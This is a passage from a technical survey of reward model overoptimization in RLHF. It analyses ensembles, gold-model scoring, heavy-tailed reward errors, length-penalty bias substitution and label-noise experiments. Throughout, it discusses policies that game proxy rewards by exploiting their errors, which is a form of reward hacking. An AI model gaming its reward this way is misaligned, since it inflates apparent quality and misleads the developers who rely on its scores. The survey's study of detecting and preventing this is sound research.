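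Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) would reject D if it contained tokens to which the reward model assigns low probability, even though all five members overrate it. BSPO can therefore prevent some shared errors, but not one present throughout the preference dataset, such as a preference for confident answers.

### When the gold model stands in for people

So far, "true reward" could mean either the gold score or people's considered judgement. Call these g and h. Measured against the gold model, a member's score is

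r_i = g + c + u_i,

but measured against people it is

r_i = h + (g − h) + c + u_i.

The gold model labels all the training data, so every ensemble member is trained on the gold model's mistakes. The difference g − h is therefore part of the error that all members share.

The experiment will show overoptimization with every ensemble rule if the gold model scores D at 0.5, but an improving policy if it scores D at 3.0.

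Gold-scored experiments can overstate the share of the error that a remedy removes because they don't count the gold model's own errors. Suppose that one ensemble member's error relative to the gold model has variance 1, and that half of this variance is shared by all members. Averaging five members lowers the variance to 0.6, a reduction of 40%. If the gold model's own errors add an independent variance of 0.5, the same averaging lowers the variance relative to people from 1.5 to 1.1, a reduction of 27%. Averaging removes 0.4 in both cases, so it helps by either standard.

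Replacing the gold model with an imperfect independent judge makes the members' shared error seem larger than it is, whereas a gold model that supplied the training labels makes it seem smaller. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the members' errors, they add the same amount to every member's apparent error. Afrin and Shihab prove that this added amount looks exactly like shared error and leaves disagreement between members unchanged.

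One proposal is to measure the ensemble members' errors against two judges whose own errors are unrelated, then take the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The judges' errors drop out on average. This works best with very different kinds of judges, such as a program that checks answers and a separate language model. The gold model shouldn't be one of the two, because the members have already learned its errors.

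### A ceiling set by the comparisons

Even a remedy that dealt with errors as well as possible could not improve a policy indefinitely, because a finite set of comparisons contains limited information. Aouad and colleagues calculate the limit in a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The preference dataset contains M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain in true reward is then at most

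σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, it uses a standard inequality that relates averages under two distributions. For any t > 0,

t × gain ≤ K + log E[exp(t(R − μ))],

where R is the reward of a response from the starting policy. For normal rewards, the last term is t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

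For the data limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM suit the prompt on average. The labels provide no information about any other response, so the policy's expected reward from those is only the average, μ. At best, the labels would determine the exact reward of every compared response, and the policy would choose the highest. The expected maximum of N normal variables is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and allowing for prompts with no suitable compared response adds the 1 inside the logarithm.

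With pM = 1,000, log(2,001) is 7.6 and the ceiling is 3.9σ. With pM = 100,000, the logarithm is 12.2 and the ceiling is 4.9σ. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by only one standard deviation. Moving the policy more than 7.6 nats in the smaller case, or 12.2 nats in the larger, doesn't raise the ceiling.

The ceiling applies to every policy that relies on these comparisons alone, whether the developer trains it against one reward model, an ensemble or a weight-averaged model. Remedies that use only these comparisons can bring a policy closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. The result only partly covers Constrained RLHF and HedgeTune because they also use true scores, which M does not include, to choose a threshold or the number of samples.

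In this model, overoptimization is avoidable. Aouad and colleagues consider an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the labels. A policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so the true reward levels off as K increases but never falls. A fall after the peak must come from a proxy that scores some responses higher than the data justify. A remedy could in principle eliminate the whole fall without producing better responses than the original proxy did at its peak.

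Random label noise does not change the maximum gain a policy can achieve. With enough comparisons, its gain can still grow at the same rate, although noisier labels may require more comparisons. Systematic errors are different because the model depends on the labels reflecting the true reward. If gold rewards and human judgements are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, a policy that gains 4.9 standard deviations in gold reward by selecting on it gains only about 3.5 in human judgement.

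#### Are the rewards independent and normal?

Aouad and colleagues checked the distribution of gold scores on four prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. All four distributions departed fairly mildly from normal, with a longer tail on the low side and skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Unusually good responses should therefore be rarer than under a normal distribution.

The independence assumption matters much more, but only for the data limit. That limit requires that a comparison provide no information about responses outside it, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. The KL limit also holds for related responses, provided that their rewards under the starting policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

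Suppose reward depends on a single normally distributed feature, and the developer knows this but not whether more of the feature is better. One accurate comparison is enough to find out. The policy can then gain σ√(2K) by using its full KL budget. With M = 1 and p = 1, the formula gives a ceiling of 1.5σ, which this policy would exceed after 1.1 nats of KL divergence.

The experiments also show that the independence assumption can't be literally true. The 128 evaluation prompts were separate from the training prompts, and the sampled responses had almost certainly never appeared in a comparison. If rewards were independent, the proxies would have gained nothing, but they gained a good deal. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes between prompts, but they don't measure it. The values 3.9σ and 4.9σ therefore illustrate how slowly the ceiling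 rises in the model and are not limits for any real dataset.

The slow growth has good experimental support. The team increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached for each proxy. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. More data clearly brings diminishing returns, but the fit doesn't test the height of the ceiling, because each curve had a free intercept and slope.

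### Rare but enormous errors

The error's variance alone does not determine whether optimization lowers the true reward. If the true reward and the error are independent and normal with equal variances, optimizing their sum, the proxy reward, raises both equally. Half of any gain in proxy reward is then a gain in true reward, however far the optimization goes.

Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. It does this by very occasionally giving responses with enormous proxy rewards.

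For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability t^−3 for t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that raises their frequency to one in a thousand increases the average proxy reward by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the error were normal with the same standard deviation, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 1.5 nats.

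If true rewards are normally distributed, a divergence of 0.013 nats can raise their average by at most 0.16 standard deviations. As the errors become rarer and larger, this limit approaches zero while the proxy gain stays at 1.5. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They note that the policies in their proof are not the only ones with high rewards, so what happens in practice depends on how training proceeds.

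If the enormous errors are seed errors, the choice of ensemble rule matters. With five members whose independent errors follow the distribution above, averaging makes an error above 1,000 only about 25 times rarer than it is for a single member, because one member's error of 5,000 is enough to produce it. The minimum exceeds 1,000 only if all five members make such an error, which has a probability of 10^−45. UWO is similarly effective because it penalizes variance. If one member scores a response at 5,000 and the other four score it at zero, the mean is 1,000 but the variance is 4 million. None of the rules helps if the members share the error.

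In theory, constrained RLHF looks especially vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors. It searches for the policy closest to the starting model that reaches a given average reward, and with such errors, a policy can reach that average through a few responses with enormous scores. Moskovitz and colleagues could not have encountered this problem, because the METEOR and intent scores they used can't exceed 1. A developer with an unbounded reward model could cap the score of each response. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that it can distort tasks in which extreme outcomes matter, such as trading.

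Their measurements suggest that reward models are not usually heavy-tailed. They examined a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B, a larger open model. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. The smaller model's scores for random token strings were also approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. The team also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and two reward models are a small sample.

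If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward. In their example, the true reward V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals V when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and equals V plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 when V is inside it. The error averages zero at every value of V. Selecting responses with a proxy reward of at least 1 gives an average true reward of 0.74, but raising the cutoff to 4 lowers the average to 0.32, because more of the selected responses are then mediocre ones that scored high by chance.

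As the cutoff rises, the average eventually stops falling and approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the noisy responses, those with V near 1 need the smallest positive error to pass. The example still supports their argument, since the true reward stays bounded and falls over a wide range of cutoffs even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed. Averaging several reward models with independent noise would reduce this effect, but a shared error with the same pattern would remain.

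### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers sometimes try to remove a known shared error directly, for instance by subtracting a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can shift the optimization onto a different bias. They also prove that developers can't tell whether this will happen by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses.

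Their argument uses a policy whose responses have three normally distributed features: length, confidence and quality. True reward depends only on quality, but the proxy also rewards length and confidence. Under a KL penalty, rewarding one feature also shifts any feature correlated with it in the starting policy's responses. If the features have unit variance and the proxy weights and KL weight are all 1, removing the reward for length shifts every other feature by minus its correlation with length. The correlations below are invented.

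| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Bias removed |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better responses, but more confidence |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias displaced |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The four rows have the same proxy, correction and true reward, and differ only in the starting policy. A fixed test set contains the same responses with the same scores in all four cases, so the proxy's accuracy on it is the same, as is any other statistic calculated from it. The test set therefore can't be used to tell the cases apart, even if it includes the exact true reward of every response.

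Lamparth and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, the algorithm on which Dr.GRPO is based, using different length penalties. With the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty evidently caused the damage. Displaced optimization pressure may not explain all of it, because the rise in confidence was small next to the loss of accuracy, and a length penalty might also discourage the model from working through a question before answering.

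The proof covers corrections aimed at a named feature, so it does not apply directly to ensembles or weight averaging. The concern it raises about fixed test sets still seems relevant, because WARM and a two-member ensemble had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the policies that Ramé and colleagues trained against them had clearly different control rewards.

Gold-scored experiments avoid part of the problem because the gold model scores the trained policy's own responses, so a correction that lowers the gold reward will be detected. Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing the policies trained before and after a correction is enough to distinguish the four outcomes if the researcher knows the true reward and measures the other biases. This follows almost immediately from how they define the outcomes, but it shows that a gold score is not enough without measurements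 of the other biases. An average gold score alone can't distinguish between the two rows of the table in which true reward improves, or between the two in which it falls.

A gold model can also score a displaced bias as an improvement. Suppose it correctly rewards quality but also adds 1.5 points per unit of confidence. In the row where the bias is displaced, quality falls by 0.3 and confidence rises by 0.3, so the gold reward changes by −0.3 + 0.45 = +0.15. Measuring confidence separately would reveal the shift. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's responses, and repeating the test with a second starting policy. None of the 30 published bias corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another.

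## Experiments that vary the synthetic setup itself

In a gold-scored experiment, the researcher chooses how noisy the labels are, how much larger the gold model is than the proxies, how far to push the optimization and how often to collect new labels. If a remedy's gain depends mainly on one of these choices, changing that choice should shrink the gain. Researchers have varied some of these choices directly, but the only evidence about the others comes from comparing experiments that differ in several ways at once.

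### Random flips and biased labels

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and the researcher then flips each label with probability ε. The new labels favour A with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

With ε = 0.25, a preference of 0.8 becomes 0.65, and a preference of 0.5 doesn't change. Flips move preferences towards 0.5 but don't reverse them if ε is below 0.5, so a reward model can still learn the right order with enough labels. Flipping 25% of labels halves a preference's distance from 0.5, so finding the better response in a closely matched pair takes about four times as many labels. With 35% flipped, it takes about eleven times as many.

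A bias can reverse the order. Suppose annotators pick the longer response in 30% of comparisons without considering anything else. If A is the longer response and careful judgement favours it only 40% of the time, then

p′ = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58,

and most labels favour the worse response. The same happens to any longer response that careful judgement favours between 29% and 50% of the time. Collecting more labels only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong order.

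*ROPO* (2024) describes random flips as the standard assumption in research on noisy labels. Human errors are probably less uniform, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) examined the fifth of a dataset where reward model scores least supported the labels. Training on those labels made a reward model worse, and reversing them made it better. Random flips would give the same result, since reward model scores tend to contradict a flipped label wherever it occurs, so the finding doesn't show that human errors cluster on certain pairs.

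In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how noise affects overoptimization. They trained 7-billion-parameter models separately on labels from three sources: crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of the labels flipped, and a single GPT-4 prompt that gave nearly the same answers every time. The simulated annotators were different prompts for three OpenAI models. Each model was judged by the same kind of annotator that had labeled its training data, but no labels were flipped when the pool judged.

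Win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued with human labels and with the noisy pool. With the single GPT-4 prompt, they kept rising, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, which the human results contradicted. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but its labels were far more consistent. A human label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4.

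The team then tested the label flips and the variety of annotators separately. In best-of-n sampling, the pool of annotators without flips showed no decline, while the single GPT-4 prompt with flips showed one. Flipping 25% or 35% of the labels caused a decline, but flipping 17.5% did not.

Dubois and colleagues adopted a 25% noise rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimization. Coste and colleagues justify the same rate by human disagreement, citing studies in which annotators agreed on 60–75% of pairs. But two people disagree more often than either one errs. If each errs independently with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so agreement of 60–75% implies an ε between about 15% and 28%. The lower part of this range is below the rate at which a decline appeared in AlpacaFarm. With a lower but equally defensible noise rate, best-of-n sampling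 might have shown no decline for an ensemble to prevent.

However, overoptimization also occurs with clean labels. Gao and colleagues observed this, as did Wolf and colleagues, who trained their first reward models on only 1,000 comparisons.

Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor guide to the harm that label noise does. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that, up to a point, randomly flipping labels did not affect reward model performance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80.4% when a quarter of its training labels were replaced with random ones and 75.7% when half were. (When labels have two options, replacing half of them at random is equivalent to flipping a quarter.) This fits the formula, because flips shrink the margin between two responses before they change their order. But best-of-n sampling picks the response with the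 highest score, so a few errors among the top scores can do much more harm than their effect on average accuracy suggests.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found a similar contrast in control tasks. Compared with rewards learned from clean labels, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the behaviour of the trained policies.

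### Why ensembles gained more with noisy labels

In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues' ensembles improved the gold score by up to 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones, even though all five members had learned from the same flipped labels. Much of this difference comes from how improvement is measured. With 44-million-parameter proxies, uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) beat a single reward model in 57.2% of best-of-n comparisons with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. In PPO, the figures were 60.2% and 63.0%. Both differences between clean and noisy labels are about as large as the reported standard deviations or smaller.

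Noise therefore lowered the single models' average score considerably but hardly made them lose more often. A few very bad choices could explain this. The same absolute improvement is also a larger percentage of a lower baseline.

Label noise seems to create some errors that an ensemble can remove. Reward models memorize wrong labels somewhat differently in each training run, so the same flipped label can lead to different errors in different members. Consistent with this, the members' scores disagreed more from the start of PPO when the labels were noisy.

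With synthetic labels, a researcher could flip a different random quarter of the labels for each ensemble member and compare the result with an ordinary ensemble, whose members share the same flips. A large improvement would mean that errors from the shared flips had been limiting the ordinary ensemble. The same test with human labels would require several people to judge each pair.

Aouad and colleagues used more realistic noise, drawing each label at random with the probability implied by the difference between the two responses' gold scores. Most of the wrong labels therefore fell on pairs with similar gold scores. The noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the peak gold reward still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested only single proxy reward models, without any remedies for overoptimization.

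Their noise doesn't reverse preferences on average, and neither do uniform flips. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested what it calls systematic noise, which shifted the rating scale without reversing preferences. None of these experiments trained an ensemble on labels biased strongly enough to reverse the preferences. An ensemble would be unlikely to help there, since its members would share the error.

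### The gold model's size and family

A gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues explain that this imitates human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture. Their results at three proxy sizes don't support the idea that a remedy works only because the proxies are so much weaker than the gold model. The table gives UWO's percentage win rate against a single reward model, with 25% label noise and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model for all three sizes.

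| Proxy size | Gold model is larger by a factor of | Best-of-12,500 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 1,000 | 61.3 | 59.0 |
| 44 million | 160 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 5 | 73.8 | 63.1 |

The advantage did not shrink as the gap closed, and in best-of-n sampling it was largest with the largest proxies. Larger models memorize flipped labels more easily, which might give an ensemble more errors to remove, but that is a guess. Wolf and colleagues also found that combining reward models helped more when the models were larger.

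Both experiments changed the size of the proxy and kept the gold model fixed, as Gao and colleagues did. This changed the proxy's ability along with the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so the two effects are hard to separate. Training the same proxies on labels from a small and a large gold model would separate them better.

A gold model from the same family as the proxies may also share their mistakes. Gao and colleagues built all their models from GPT-3. Coste and colleagues used Pythia proxies and a gold model based on LLaMA, a separate family from Meta. Gold scores still rose and then fell, and ensembles helped, so neither result requires the proxy and gold models to come from the same family.

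This is only indirect evidence, because the two studies also differed in their data, policies and label noise. The model families also aren't fully independent, since both were trained on large collections of public web text.

### How far the experiments push

A remedy can push the decline beyond the measured range without eliminating it, as in the invented best-of-n curves earlier. For example, if a remedy lowers β from 0.25 to 0.17 with α = 1, the peak moves to d ≈ 2.94, or about 15,500 samples, just beyond the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues tested.

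Running the experiment a little longer would not reveal the decline. At 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues used, the gain would be less than 1% below its peak. A 5% drop would take about 1.1 million samples per prompt. If each sample took as much GPU time as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 prompts would require about 64,000 GPU hours.

The remedy in this example is still worthwhile, because within the range it raises the best gain from 1.00 to 1.47. Only the claim that it eliminates overoptimization depends on where the experiment stops. For best-of-n sampling, that claim may also matter little in practice. Dubois and colleagues found that the best n was around 16, and a developer who draws 16 responses doesn't need to know what happens at a million.

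PPO can go much further than best-of-n sampling. Wolf and colleagues ran it for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty, and the gold scores of their first-round policies dropped below zero beyond about 200 nats. Coste and colleagues ran PPO without a penalty, and the decline they saw also fell well within their measured range. Stopping an experiment too early to see the decline is therefore less of a concern with PPO than with best-of-n sampling.

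The distances are harder to compare. Coste and colleagues estimated the divergence in PPO as half the average squared log ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is close to the KL divergence only when the models are similar. If a policy is confined to one in a million of the starting model's responses, the log ratio is always 13.8, so the true divergence is 13.8 nats, but the formula gives 95 if it uses the probabilities of whole responses. The estimate doesn't affect the gold scores, but 150 nats in their plots may not represent the same divergence as 150 nats elsewhere.

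### Settings chosen by gold score

Coste and colleagues chose λ and the KL penalty weight by the final gold score, which favours methods with more settings to try. Suppose the settings make no difference and win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The best of five runs will look about 2.3 points better than average, and the best of 25 about 3.9 points better. A remedy with five values of λ and five penalty weights would therefore appear about 1.6 points better than a baseline with five penalty weights.

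UWO's win rates of 59–63% in PPO are too high for selection to explain. Most reasonable values of λ also worked about equally well, and UWO matched or beat a single reward model at every penalty weight, so that result doesn't depend on choosing the right weight. Selection is a bigger concern when the difference is only a point or two, or when each result comes from one run.

In contrast, choosing the stopping point by gold score helps the baseline by ending its training before the decline that the remedy is supposed to prevent.

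Settings that work with a gold model may also be wrong for human labels. Dubois and colleagues tuned PPO separately for each kind of label and chose a KL penalty weight of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. They caution that the right weight depends on the scale of the reward and on when training stops, so the tenfold difference may not be due to the labels alone. The best stopping point differed less, with performance peaking after 40–80 steps for both kinds of label.

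A policy that does well with simulated judges may not do well with people. PPO raised the win rate against an OpenAI reference model from 36.7% to 46.8% when simulated judges chose the winners. When crowdworkers chose, the best PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels had a win rate of only 43%, compared with 44% for the starting policy. The policy trained on the more consistent GPT-4 labels reached 50%, so the noise that made the simulation more realistic also made it worse for training a policy that people would use.

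Methods transferred from simulated to human feedback much better than individual policies did. When the team retrained the methods on human labels and had people judge the results, the rank correlation with the simulated ranking was 0.98. Counting only models the team had trained lowered it to 0.94. This is encouraging for remedies chosen by gold score, but the comparison covered only a few methods, such as PPO, best-of-n sampling and further supervised training. It included no ensembles, and the methods it covered differ more from one another than an ensemble does from a single reward model.

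### Collecting new labels in every round

Most gold-scored experiments collect all their labels before policy training begins. Developers can instead label the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, the total gain is

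k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Repeating the process therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak's height and its distance from the starting policy both grow in proportion to k, so four rounds would make the peak four times as high. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf and colleagues measured much smaller benefits over four rounds. Gold scores improved, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth, regardless of how the team combined the data and reward models or initialized the policy.

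The experiment doesn't refute the prediction, because the most successful version broke its assumptions. That version returned to the original policy at the start of each round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. The version that continued from the previous policy fit the assumptions better, but it overoptimized in the early rounds and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. Shorter rounds, with new labels before the decline began, might have worked better.

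Starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final parameters led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had badly overoptimized still did not recover.

The advantage of pooling the comparisons from every round came partly from more data, since the pool grew from 1,000 to 4,000. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also led to much better policies than those of the first round. Labels on the current policy's responses therefore helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

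Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale, compared their full distributions, and found some remaining overoptimization that the average scores did not show. In every round, the two distributions moved further apart again at high KL divergence.

Fresh labels may reduce the need for an ensemble, because they cover the unfamiliar responses on which reward models tend to disagree. Wolf and colleagues could not test this fully, since their ensembles had one member from each round. Averaging those members' parameters worked about as well as averaging their scores, with some differences at intermediate distances. Training several reward models with different seeds in each round would show whether ensembles like those Coste and colleagues used still help with fresh labels.

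### Annotators who disagree

A gold model gives each response a single score, so its preferences are always consistent, but the majority preferences of a group of people may not be. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of them then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

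A reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons would fit them best by giving the responses the same score. Every member of an ensemble would tend to do this, so UWO would have little disagreement to penalize, even though a third of annotators object to each majority preference. Ensemble variance measures how much training runs differ, and it can be small even when people disagree widely.

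*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect no preference and others reflect weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked. Flipping labels at random can't imitate this, because it treats every pair as having a correct answer.

AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators partially test whether variety among annotators causes a decline, and without the random label flips it did not. But prompts for three related models are a weak substitute for people with different values. One prompt asked for a preference for long responses and another for short ones, so these two biases would tend to cancel. The crowdworkers' biases did not cancel, as they chose the longer response 62% of the time and the response with a list 69% of the time.

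Reward models may also predict people's ratings less well where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward model scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with average human ratings over all examples. In four subsets chosen for high disagreement, the correlation ranged from about the same to almost zero. Some of the drop is expected, because when annotators disagree about most examples, the average ratings lie closer together and leave less variation for any model to predict.

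Other recent experiments directly use differences between annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. It used labels from 227 people to train policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automated judge, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 39.3% to 44.4% and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's from 26.4% to 28.8%. These scores don't show whether the method delays or prevents overoptimization. RE-PO could also treat a minority with consistent but unusual preferences as unreliable.

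*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) is closer to UWO, but it lowers the reward where annotators disagree as well as where the model is uncertain. Its experiments used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, and the researchers wrote the annotations themselves. Applying the same penalty to a language model would require several human judgements of each pair of responses and a reward model that could predict disagreement on new ones.

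## Experiments with human preference labels and automated judges

Reward models trained on human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels must handle the inconsistencies and biases of real annotators. In most experiments with these models, however, a larger reward model or an automated judge still scores the trained policy.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles using human preference labels and automated judges. They found that ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it, a less favourable conclusion than Coste and colleagues reached.

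### Five pretraining runs at three sizes

All the reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained model, which could make them too similar. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5 models from scratch, five at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of web text each model saw. They then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

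They used these to build two kinds of five-member ensemble. Each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from a different pretraining run. The members of a finetune ensemble share one pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

Two of the three tasks had human preference labels: the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues (TL;DR), and Anthropic's comparisons of how helpful an assistant's replies are. In the third, XSum/NLI, the policy summarized articles and was rewarded for factual consistency. The reward models for that task learned from pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other, rather than from comparisons.

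To keep scores comparable between members on every prompt, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the comparison loss,

η (r(x, y_preferred) + r(x, y_rejected))²,

with η = 0.01, which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. This should also remove much of the harmless disagreement that rescaling across the whole dataset leaves behind.

The policy was a T5 model for the summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for the assistant replies. Best-of-n sampling used up to 64 samples on TL;DR and 32 on helpfulness. For PPO, the team trained a separate policy for each KL penalty weight and ran each one roughly to convergence. Coste and colleagues instead tracked reward and KL divergence during training, but a policy partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at that divergence.

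The main scorer was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. It agreed with 79.5% of held-out human labels on TL;DR, compared with 71.4% for the average XL model. Eisenstein and colleagues recognized that its errors might be correlated with those of the smaller models, so they also had PaLM 2 Large judge some of the policies.

### Similar accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. At the XL size, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.8 points on TL;DR and 0.6 on helpfulness. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. The table gives the average score of the summary that an XL model picked from 64, first as scored by that model and then by the others. A randomly drawn summary scored 0.67.

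| Scorer | Score of the chosen summary | Gain over a random summary |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Reward models from other pretraining runs measured only 76% of the gain measured by the reward model used for selection. Those from the same run measured 89%, so using them would miss about half of the overestimate. Larger reward models did not eliminate the gap.

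Two XL reward models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, and two from the same run did so 57% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. As PPO training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less similar, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensembles did poorly because all the members came from one pretrained model. The scores above support this, but ensembles that share a pretrained model can still be useful, since Eisenstein and colleagues' finetune ensembles often did better than a single reward model.

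In an early experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two parts and trained a reward model on each. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to evaluate it. Both reward models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

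A second reward model trained on different comparisons can reveal errors that come from particular labels. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models couldn't reveal such errors in one another because they were all trained on the same labels. Bai and colleagues' two reward models were trained on different comparisons, but their base models shared the same pretraining data. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the gap between the two models' scores may therefore understate the overoptimization.

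### Gains from ensembles, and the rule for combining scores

Eisenstein and colleagues tried four rules: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The last is close to uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO). The table gives results for XL reward models with best-of-64 sampling on TL;DR and best-of-32 on helpfulness. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy.

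| Rule | TL;DR, finetune | TL;DR, pretrain | Helpfulness, finetune | Helpfulness, pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Every ensemble improved on the average single reward model, which reached 85.3% on TL;DR and 77.9% on helpfulness. Pretrain ensembles did better than finetune ensembles under every rule. The plain mean scored highest in all four columns, and the conservative rules were slightly ahead only with smaller reward models on TL;DR.

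In their gold-scored experiments, Coste and colleagues also found that the choice of rule made little difference to win rates in best-of-n sampling. But those experiments went to 8.4 nats from the starting policy, and the best of 64 is only 3.2 nats from it. Eisenstein and colleagues' results therefore don't test the claim that ensembles eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

PPO moved the policies much further, and overoptimization was obvious. The next table shows T5-XXL's average helpfulness score for policies trained against base-size reward models.

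| KL penalty weight | Single model | Finetune, mean | Finetune, mean minus s.d. | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, mean minus s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
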